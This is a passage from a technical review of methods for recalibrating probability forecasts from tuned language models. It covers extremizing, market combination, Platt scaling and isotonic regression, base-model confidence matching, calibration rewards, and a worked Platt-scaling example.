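All three models in Spiro's data gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 7 to 14 points. Averaging their forecasts can't remove this shared bias, and extremizing away from 50% would increase it for forecasts above 50%. A constant downward shift in the log-odds would be more useful.

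Aitchison and colleagues tested which models are worth combining by trying 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best mix used two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They scored each mix on a scale where 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, even though it was only the third most accurate model. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, since other models could largely replace them.

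The ranking is rough because the best mix was chosen and scored on the same questions. It still suggests that some models contribute something distinctive even when all read the same documents, but this could be independent noise as easily as different knowledge. The study also tested averaging rather than extremizing. An extremizing factor slightly above 1 is plausible for calibrated models with dissimilar training, but there is little reason to go above 1 for a group of similar tuned models.

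### A model combined with a market

A market price reflects traders' private knowledge, some of which a language model can't find by searching. Alur and colleagues combined their system's forecasts with market prices on the 1,610 market questions. The best mix, weighted 33% to the system and 67% to the market, had a Brier score of 0.106, compared with 0.126 for the system alone and 0.111 for the market alone.

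The weights had to add up to 100%, so the test couldn't show whether extremizing the weighted average would have helped. But the weights and scores imply that the system and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points. The case for extremizing is strongest if both were calibrated and the whole difference came from separate evidence. Under those assumptions, if 40% of the events happened, the best simple correction would increase the weighted average's distance from the base rate by about 9%. The increase would be 12% for a base rate of 30% and 8% for a base rate of 50%.

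So a factor slightly above 1 is reasonable here, but √3 would be far too large unless the forecasts were also underconfident. If the model has seen the market price, the overlap is greater and the factor should be smaller. Mixing forecasts also doesn't always improve accuracy. On ForecastBench's market questions, where the system was already more accurate than the market, the system scored 0.075 alone and 0.079 in the mix.

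### Transferring the factor of √3

Neyman and Roughgarden derived their factor for an average of many experts whose forecasts each reflect their evidence correctly. The factor moves that average away from a known prior. Alur and colleagues applied the factor's limiting value to the log-odds of forecasts from one system, moving them away from 50%, so several of the original assumptions don't hold.

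The number of experts matters least. For ten experts, the formula gives 1.62 instead of 1.73, so a forecast of 70% would become 80% instead of 81%. But when the supervisor is confident, the system replaces the average with the supervisor's single revised forecast. For one expert the formula gives 1, which would leave that forecast unchanged.

The change of scale has little effect in the middle of the range. With an anchor of 50%, the original rule and the log-odds version both move 60% to 67%. The original rule moves 70% to 85%, while the log-odds version moves it to 81%. The two rules diverge sharply only at higher probabilities, because the original can go above 100%.

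The choice of anchor matters more, because extremizing away from 50% can move a forecast the wrong way when the base rate isn't 50%, as with rain in Phoenix.

The most serious problem is that ten runs of one model clearly share most of their evidence, whereas the factor is a compromise for someone who doesn't know whether the experts' evidence is the same or different. In Neyman and Roughgarden's example of experts with identical evidence, the plain average achieves all of the possible improvement over the prior. Multiplying its distance from the prior by √3 leaves only 46% of that improvement.

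The factor may still help for a reason unrelated to the theorem. If each run is underconfident, any moderate push outward will correct some of the error. For a forecast of 70%, √3 gives a better expected Brier score than no correction if the right factor is above about 1.3. This would explain why √3 worked for o3, where the best factor was 2.27, but it gives no reason to expect the same result for another model. A developer who relies on this explanation should fit the factor to the model's own record.

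### When a reward counts as evidence

Tuning's own sharpening could also be justified if the reward contains information about the truth. Korbak and colleagues treat the reward as evidence in a Bayesian update. For a yes-or-no question, the update gives the right probability if

(reward for "yes" − reward for "no") / β = log-likelihood ratio for "yes"

The log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the evidence is if "yes" is true than if "no" is true. Suppose a checker gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. A verdict of "yes" is four times as likely if "yes" is true, so the log-likelihood ratio is 1.39. The difference in reward should therefore be 1.39 with β = 1, and 0.139 with β = 0.1. A difference of 1 with β = 0.1 would add 10 to the log-odds, which would be justified only if the checker made one mistake in about 22,000 verdicts.

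The evidence also has to be new to the model. If the checker relies on an encyclopedia article that the reference model has already learned, its verdict adds little, however accurate the checker is. The same problem arises when forecasters have overlapping information.

A reward for correctness meets the condition on the training questions, because a reliable check settles their answers. Users ask other questions, where the model has no such check and can rely only on what it learned from the training questions. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 70% probability on a large group of questions, and "yes" is right on 70% of them. If training teaches it to distinguish a half where "yes" is right 95% of the time from a half where it is right 45% of the time, then raising the probability to 95% on the first half is justified, but the probability on the second half has to fall to 45%. If training instead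 raises the probability to 95% on the whole group, the model has learned which answer to choose but not how likely that answer is to be right.

The type of reward matters as well as its accuracy. Applying a proper scoring rule to the model's stated probability avoids the incentive to pick the likelier answer every time. If 70% of a group of questions have the answer "yes" and the model can't tell which ones, its best forecast for each is still 70%.

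In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B in this way on 7,076 questions about news events, then tested it on another 965. They left out the KL penalty because it would have reduced accuracy by keeping the model close to its starting point. With the Brier score as the reward, the model's Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.165 and its ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.057. Its AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.751, which suggests the model also got better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

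Rewards for agreeable text can also reflect some evidence, but tuning usually shifts the model's probabilities much further than that evidence justifies. If users are right in 60% of the disputes they raise, a user's belief in a claim should multiply its odds by 1.5, which adds about 0.4 to the log-odds. With β = 0.5, a reward gap of 1 in favour of agreeing with the user adds 2, about five times as much.

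For familiar text, the right difference in reward is zero, because the reference model's probability already reflects how typical an answer is.

### Measuring bias, information and noise

Knowing whether tuning has changed what a model knows or only how strongly it reacts requires more than a Brier score. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, propose a way to separate the possible causes, known as the BIN model. As in the earlier model of overlapping evidence, an event happens if the total of many positive and negative signals is above zero. Each forecaster has an impression of that total, and three numbers describe it:

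- Bias is the average difference between the impression and the true total.
- Information is the covariance between the two, which measures how closely the impression follows the truth.
- Noise is the rest of the variance in the impression.

Forecasters treat their whole impression as evidence because they don't know which parts are bias or noise.

A coin example shows how noise leads to overconfidence. Someone has to predict whether two tosses will both land heads, which has a base rate of 25%. If they learn the first toss, they should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts have a variance of 0.0625, all of it information. Now suppose they see two results and think they are the two tosses, but one is from an unrelated toss. They say 100% when both results are heads and 0% otherwise, but the event happens only half the time when they say 100%. The variance triples to 0.1875,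 of which 0.0625 is still information and 0.125 is noise.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project and found that training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters all improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging also works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex Bayesian methods extract more information as well.

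One could fit the BIN model to forecasts from a base model and its tuned version on the same events. A general lean towards "yes" would appear as bias. Sharpening is harder to identify because it increases both noise and apparent information. Suppose the base rate is 50% and the base model has information of 0.30 and no noise. If tuning multiplied all its z-scores by 1.57, the BIN model would estimate information of 0.43 and noise of 0.18, even though tuning had added no information.

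The formulas suggest a better comparison:

information² / (information + noise)

Satopää and colleagues show that this figure is the amount of information left in a forecast after correcting for noise. In the example, it is 0.30 both before and after tuning. If the figure stays the same, tuning has only stretched the forecasts, and a suitable factor can reverse the stretching. If it falls, the forecasts have lost information that no factor can restore. AUROC provides a similar check without the model's assumptions.

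The method is less suited to testing whether tuned models hedge. The 2021 model could represent a forecaster who pulls every calibrated forecast towards 50% only with negative noise, which it doesn't allow.

Turtel and colleagues used the BIN model to compare GPT-OSS-120B before and after they trained it. The starting model had already been post-trained, so the comparison doesn't show what preference tuning changed. Using the Brier score as the reward helped mainly by increasing information, and the rise in AUROC suggests that at least some of that increase was real. Using log loss reduced noise more than using the Brier score did. These differences held up when they repeated the training with other random seeds. The results suggest that a noisier model may be good enough when someone will average many forecasts, but that a less noisy one is better when someone will act on a single forecast.

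## Recalibration methods from forecasting applied to tuned models

The right extremizing factor depends on the model, the questions and how the forecasts are combined, so anyone who wants to correct a tuned model has to estimate it. The simplest methods adjust the model's output using past outcomes, and the most involved retrain the model. Methods between these two use the base model's confidence and don't need outcomes.

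### Fitting a curve to past forecasts

A fixed factor needs no data, but someone has to guess whether the model's probabilities are too extreme or too close to 50%. Platt scaling replaces the guess with a slope and a shift fitted to forecasts with known outcomes. Isotonic regression also uses past outcomes, but it allows a curve of any shape that never slopes downward. It sorts the forecasts and averages the outcomes of neighbours wherever a higher forecast would otherwise get a lower result. Suppose forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% had the outcomes no, yes, no and yes. The middle two outcomes are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression averages them and returns 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%.

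Alur and colleagues compared these corrections on the average of ten runs of their system, which had a Brier score of 0.1140 before correction. They fitted each curve in two ways, using either the same benchmark, leaving out each question in turn, or an older benchmark.

| Correction | Fixed factor of √3 | Fitted to the same benchmark | Fitted to the older benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
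| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line through the probabilities | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling lost nearly half of its gain when fitted on the older benchmark, and it then did worse than the fixed factor. Isotonic regression kept only about a seventh of its gain.

Differences in difficulty between question sets could easily cause such a loss. A model that always gives its preferred answer 80% needs a slope of 1.6 on a set where it is right 90% of the time, but 0.6 on one where it is right 70% of the time. Fitting the curve on one set and using it on the other pushes the forecasts in the wrong direction. In Alur and colleagues' test, the transferred curves still helped a little, so the two benchmarks probably needed corrections in the same direction but of different sizes.

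Isotonic regression overfits more easily than Platt scaling because it is more flexible. It can fit a pattern in the data that is due to chance or to one kind of question, whereas Platt scaling fits only two parameters. Platt scaling is therefore safer with a few hundred forecasts.

### Offsets for different kinds of question

One way to make a fitted correction more flexible is to give each source of questions its own shift. Murphy did this in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* for ForecastBench questions from nine sources:

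new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b + offset for the source

All sources share the slope a and the shift b. A penalty on the squared source offsets keeps them close to zero unless the data strongly support larger values, which reduces overfitting for sources with few questions.

The offsets made little difference in practice, although there are good reasons to expect sources to differ. Questions about whether a swimming world record will stand resolve "yes" about 99% of the time, while those about a tenfold spike in armed conflict almost never do. Murphy found no clear overall gain from calibration for a forecaster built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling improved the score by 0.72 points on a 100-point scale when the model was given the crowd's forecast, and by 1.48 points when it wasn't. Adding offsets raised these gains to 0.98 and 1.80. For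 a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.100, a 1.80-point gain would lower it to about 0.089.

There is probably less to correct because the crowd's forecast is already a well-calibrated anchor. Even the small gains may be slightly overstated. Murphy left out one forecast at a time, but the same question often appeared with several resolution dates, so the data used for each fit could include a near-copy of the forecast left out.

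Offsets also can't repair every difference between sources. Murphy reports that the system was overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. An offset moves all of a source's forecasts towards "yes" or all of them towards "no". If a source's forecasts are too extreme in both directions, that source needs its own slope. The main system's DBnomics forecasts came from a simple statistical model, so their underconfidence isn't evidence about tuned language models.

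### Learning when to rely on the model

If a market price or a crowd forecast is available, a developer also has to decide how much the language model should change it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, estimate this from past outcomes. In the simplest version, with one model, the combined forecast is

market forecast + w × (model forecast − market forecast)

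The weight w measures how well the disagreement between the model and the market predicts the market's error. Suppose that whenever the model was 10 points below the market, the market turned out to be 2 points too high on average. The best weight is then 0.2, and if the market says 70% and the model says 55%, the combined forecast is 67%. The weight can also be negative, which pushes the market's forecast away from the model's. With a weight of −0.2, the combined forecast would be 73%.

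Tiwari and colleagues fit one set of weights to all past questions and another to each source, then mix the two. The source's own weights make up half of the mix when it has 50 resolved questions and 80% when it has 200. They then recalibrate the result with isotonic regression. At every step they use only outcomes that were known when the forecast was due. Until 150 questions have resolved, the system returns the outside forecast.

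The test used 4,974 questions from markets, forecasting crowds and statistical series, and four open models that were given neither the news nor the outside forecast. The best single model had a Brier score 25% worse than the recalibrated outside forecasts. Combining the models with those forecasts still improved the score by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The corrections were larger where few people had traded or forecast.

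Most of the gain came from combining the forecasts. Recalibrating the outside forecasts alone gave a Brier score of 0.0757 with Platt scaling and 0.0756 with isotonic regression. With thousands of questions, isotonic regression, the more flexible method, no longer does worse than Platt scaling, but it isn't much better.

When the models saw the outside forecast first, the best possible gain from combining the two forecasts fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072, as one would expect if their information overlapped more. A developer who plans to combine a model with a market should therefore ask for the model's forecast before showing it the price. However, the models made all their forecasts after the events. Tiwari and colleagues required each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the forecast date, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out every leak.

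### Estimating the anchor from guesses about other forecasters

All the fitted corrections need past outcomes. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, estimate the anchor for a single new question without past outcomes. They ask each forecaster for a probability and a guess at the average of everyone else's probabilities.

Someone with no private evidence should expect other people's forecasts to average out at the starting probability that they all share. Someone whose evidence points upward will expect the others to be somewhat higher too, but less so than their own forecast. Peker and Wilkening therefore draw a line through the guesses, plotted against the forecasts, and find the point where the two are equal. Suppose the line is

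guess = 0.42 + 0.4 × own forecast

The two are equal at 70%, so 70% is the estimated anchor. An average forecast of 60% is below the anchor, which suggests that people's private evidence points towards "no". Extremizing by a factor of 3 away from 70% lowers the forecast to 38%. Extremizing by the same factor away from 50% would raise it to 77%.

They tried this on 910 tasks, including science statements, American football trivia and the prices of artworks, mostly with 80 to 100 people per task. People were too inclined to believe the statements, and the average forecast was on the correct side of 50% in only 69% of the tasks. It was on the correct side of the estimated anchor in 77%. The improvement came entirely from false statements. For true ones, the average forecast was on the wrong side of the estimated anchor more often than it was on the wrong side of 50%. The corrected forecasts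 were still better calibrated than forecasts pushed away from 50%.

The problem they address also affects language models, since GPT-5.1 and the models in Spiro's test leaned towards "yes". But the solution may not transfer, because ten runs of one model give few distinct forecasts to fit a line to, and it is unclear whether a model can predict the forecasts of other models or other runs.

### Matching the base model's confidence

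Correcting a model's answer probabilities usually requires questions with known answers, which are expensive to obtain in fields such as medicine. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) tried using only five labelled questions per task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use none. Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), chooses a temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's.

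Suppose that on a question with two options, the base model gives A 70% and the tuned model gives A 95%. A temperature of about 3.5 lowers the tuned model's 95% to 70%. On another question, the base model gives A 60% and the tuned model gives B 90%. Matching the base model would mean lowering B to 40%, but no temperature can lower it below 50%, and even reaching 50% takes an infinite temperature. A few such questions can make the fitted temperature far too high and leave the tuned model underconfident. The base model's 60% also refers to a different answer, so it isn't a suitable target for confidence in B. DACA therefore uses only the questions on which the two models choose the same answer.

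On the 57 subjects of MMLU, DACA lowered the ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. A temperature fitted to known answers lowered it only to 0.098, probably because each subject had few labelled questions. DACA can also use another company's base model. Luo, Wang and colleagues used a Gemma base model to correct GPT-4o on medical exam questions, which lowered the ECE from 0.212 to 0.070. *DiCal* also uses a base model as its reference, and its calibration plots are close to those from a temperature fitted to known answers.

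DACA discards the questions on which a tuned model and its base model disagree, and there can be many of them. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the typical tuned model disagreed with its base model on 29% of the medical questions and 47% of a set of mathematics problems. When they gradually put the discarded questions back, calibration improved until about half were included, then got worse.

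They weight each disagreement by how close it is. If the base model gives its favourite answer 50% and the tuned model's choice 40%, the ratio of the second to the first is 0.8. They calculate the same ratio for several other base models and average the results. If the average is 0.7, the question gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, while every question on which the models agree gets a weight of 1. This lowered the average ECE from 0.067 to 0.051 on the medical questions and from 0.078 to 0.057 on the mathematics problems. DACA had already made most of the improvement. Without any correction, the ECEs on the medical questions were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5.

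Both methods produce a single temperature, so they can't undo a distortion that differs from question to question. The *BaseCal* tests on exam questions showed the same limit. Both methods also carry over any errors in the base model. Agreement between the base and tuned models is some evidence that an answer is right, so the base model's confidence may be a little too low on the questions where they agree, which are the ones DACA uses.

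The tests cover answer probabilities for a fixed set of options. When a tuned model reads the news, reasons for several pages and writes "70%", there is no equally convenient base model distribution to compare it with. For such forecasts, it is still more practical to recalibrate using past outcomes.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao, Hou and colleagues train the tuned model further on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They start from the tuned model because developers often don't release the earlier versions. Like Xie and colleagues in their supervised repair, they score the model by log loss on the right answer, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

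They trained four models on 3,000 questions from MMLU and two other datasets, one medical and one on elementary science, and tested them on 2,000 other questions from the same sources. These are the ECEs:

| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Regularized version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
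| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |

Fine-tuning cut the expected calibration error from 14–20% to 2–7% and raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. The models also kept most of what they had learned from preference tuning. In comparisons with the original models' answers, GPT-4 chose the fine-tuned models' answers between 46% and 62% of the time.

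Fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling is less clear than it appears in the table. When Xiao, Hou and colleagues also measured the calibration of the probabilities for all four options, temperature scaling did better on all four models. On science questions from a dataset not used in training, temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE for Tülu and Vicuna, but fine-tuning had a far lower ECE for OLMo (0.023 against 0.116) and Mistral. Fine-tuning seems worthwhile when a single temperature leaves a large calibration error, but a developer should try temperature scaling first.

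The regularized version in the last column aims for higher accuracy by also training the model to predict the text of the questions. On its own, this training raised accuracy to about 90% but left calibration poor. To limit the miscalibration, Xiao, Hou and colleagues add a second penalty. Before each pass through the data, they sort the questions into ten groups by the model's confidence and calculate the accuracy in each group. During training, the penalty pulls the model's confidence towards the accuracy of its group. Used alone, this penalty reduces the model to random guessing, with an accuracy of 25% and an ECE close to zero.

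With both parts, accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points on the test questions, but by only 2 to 8 points on the science dataset that wasn't used in training, so a large part of what the models learned was specific to their training datasets.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues explain the two versions with an accuracy threshold. The threshold is the accuracy of their target model, which is the most accurate model with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. A model below the threshold is in what they call the calibratable regime, where it can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above the threshold, some calibration error is unavoidable. If the threshold is 60%, a reasonably trained model that is right half of the time can have an ECE anywhere from 0 to 0.20. One that is right 85% of the time must have an ECE above zero, and it could be as high as 0.50.

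The impossibility above the threshold follows from the definition, because a more accurate model with no calibration error would itself be the target and the threshold would move up. Accuracy alone doesn't prevent calibration, since a model that is always right and always 100% confident is perfectly calibrated. The threshold describes what a particular architecture can reach with current training methods, and Xiao, Hou and colleagues leave open how to find it for a given model. They infer that preference-tuned models usually lie below it, because light fine-tuning improved both accuracy and ECE. This supports the more practical claim that calibration can be restored without losing accuracy.

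### Rewarding well-calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) asks the model to state its confidence, and rewards it for being calibrated as well as for being right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* gives the reward as

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

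p² − (c − p)²

The expected score is therefore highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states that probability, p, as its confidence. If p is 70%, stating 70% gives an average score of 0.49, while stating 95% gives about 0.43.

The accuracy term matters as much as the Brier term. If the Brier score were the only reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0%. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) keeps a reward for accuracy for this reason.

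Finlay and colleagues at Cohere ask the model for its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers. The first number should reflect how often the model solves the problem, and the second how likely this particular answer is to be right. If six out of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the target for the first number is 75% in every attempt. The target for the second is 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other two. Before the model reasons, nothing distinguishes the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. Using each attempt's own result as the first target would therefore lead to the same best answer on average, but averaging over eight attempts makes the target much less noisy.

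On a set of mathematics problems, this method gave a 7-billion-parameter model an ECE 52.5% lower than that of the best method that elicits confidence only once. It also had the best Brier score and AUROC, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it also had the best ECE, but no clear lead in Brier score or AUROC. The benefit carried over to two sets of questions unlike the training data, but was less clear on a third.

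The main difficulty with such rewards is that a model learns only from the confidence levels it states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many of the answers were wrong. The training signal for each number is proportional to how often the model uses it, so a model that nearly always writes "95%" gets almost no training signal for writing "40%", however badly "95%" scores.

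Training Qwen3 8B with RLCR lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) but did not improve its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model mostly reported a few confidence values, and training changed how often it used each one until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

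The paper's remedy is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones, which still averages 60%. The training data contain equal numbers of answers for each target, so the model is trained on the whole range of confidence levels. It learns both the reasoning and the confidence from right answers, but only the confidence from wrong ones. Starting reinforcement learning from this version improved calibration and AUROC for five reinforcement learning methods, with about the same accuracy.

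### Forecasters trained on real outcomes

The same kind of reward works for real-world events once they have resolved. Turtel and colleagues' training on news events improved both ECE and AUROC. Event forecasts may be less prone to the clustering problem, because a model forecasting many different events already produces a wide range of probabilities, whereas a model rating its own answers rarely assigns low probabilities. But training on outcomes doesn't guarantee calibration, and Eternis-Forecaster was still overconfident at high probabilities.

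Training a second, much smaller model to correct the forecaster takes less compute than retraining the forecaster itself. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) uses a Llama model with one billion parameters for this. The small model takes the question and the first model's forecast and outputs a range of plausible probabilities, whose average is the corrected forecast. Because it needs only the text of the forecast, it works with commercial models whose internals are hidden.

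The small model learns from outcomes and from how much human forecasters disagreed. Outcomes alone can't show how wide the range should be, because "about 60%, give or take 7 points" and "about 60%, give or take 20 points" have the same average and so get the same score whether or not the event happens. Greater disagreement among forecasters suggests a wider range. For Polymarket, where individual forecasts aren't available, Dai and colleagues use the movement of the price over time, which is a rougher guide.

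The training set had 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025, and the test set had 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The corrected forecasts were generally more accurate and better calibrated than those from standard methods such as Platt scaling. They were also better than forecasts from models trained specifically for forecasting, and applying the correction to those models improved their forecasts further. The correction also improved forecasts on questions from Kalshi, which weren't in the training data.

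This correction depends on the question as well as the original probability, so it can change the order of the forecasts and repair distortions that no single curve can. This also makes the improvement harder to interpret, because some of it may come from patterns the small model has learned in how certain kinds of question tend to resolve.

### A worked procedure

Platt scaling is a reasonable starting point for most people who forecast with a tuned model. Suppose models A and B have forecast the same 100 events. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model uses only two probabilities, and both sort the events into the same two groups.

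| Events | Happened | Model A's forecast | Model B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 (70%) | 90% | 60% |
| 60 | 18 (30%) | 20% | 40% |

The first step is to collect an unbiased set of forecasts. A question such as "Will the minister resign by December?" can resolve in October only if the answer is "yes", so a sample of every question resolved so far will contain too many "yes" outcomes. The developer should wait until all the questions due by a certain date have resolved. The forecasts should also come from the same prompt, search tools and number of runs that the developer will use later. For a group of models, it matters whether the correction comes before or after averaging. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* examined this choice for human forecasters. Correcting each model first reduces its own bias, while correcting the average also compensates for evidence diluted by averaging.

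Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so forecasts need to be limited to a narrower range. The limits should not be too close to 0% and 100%, because a forecast of one in a million has log-odds of −13.8 and can dominate the fit if the event happens. Murphy's system normally limits its forecasts to between 2% and 98%, which keeps the log-odds between −3.9 and 3.9.

With few past forecasts, it is safer to fix the anchor at 50% or at a known base rate and fit only the slope. With more data, one can also fit the shift and so estimate the anchor from the data. For model A, an anchor of 50% gives corrected forecasts of 74% and 34%, and an anchor at the base rate of 46% gives 72% and 32%. A fitted shift gives 70% and 30%, which match the outcomes exactly.

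Fitting both numbers normally takes a standard statistics program, which finds the slope and shift with the lowest log loss. With only two groups, one can do it by hand. Model A's forecasts have log-odds of 2.20 and −1.39, and the events happened with log-odds of 0.85 and −0.85. So the slope is

(0.85 + 0.85) / (2.20 + 1.39) = 0.47

and the shift is 0.85 − 0.47 × 2.20, or about −0.19. Model B's forecasts have log-odds of 0.41 and −0.41, which gives a slope of 2.09 and a shift of 0.

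Model A's slope is below 1 because its forecasts differ by more than the outcomes justify, so it is overconfident. Model B's slope is above 1 because its forecasts differ by too little, so it is underconfident. The two models separate the events equally well, and their forecasts are identical after correction. The Brier score falls from 0.232 to 0.210 for model A and from 0.220 to 0.210 for model B. A fixed factor of √3 would have lowered model B's score to 0.211 but raised model A's to 0.269.

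With 100 events, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.2 to 0.7 for model A and from about 1.0 to 3.2 for model B. The slope is harder to estimate for a model that hedges because its forecasts lie close together. If 1 is well inside the interval, there is little reason to correct the forecasts. Tiwari and colleagues' rule of waiting for 150 resolved questions seems sensible, but a developer whose model hedges may need several hundred.

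The next step is to test the correction on later questions without refitting it. All the questions about one event should be on the same side of the split, or the test will overstate how well the correction works. Suppose there are 50 later events, and 13 of the 20 in the first group happen, as do 8 of the 30 in the second. The correction lowers Model A's Brier score on these events from 0.236 to 0.210 and Model B's from 0.220 to 0.210. If it had made the later scores worse, the most likely reasons would be too little data or a change in the kind of question.

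A new version of the model needs a new fit, because its training may have changed how it states probabilities. Suppose a developer replaces model A with model B but keeps the old slope and shift. Model B's forecasts of 60% and 40% become 50% and 41%, and its Brier score on the original 100 events worsens from 0.220 to 0.233, because the old correction makes forecasts less extreme when they were already too cautious.
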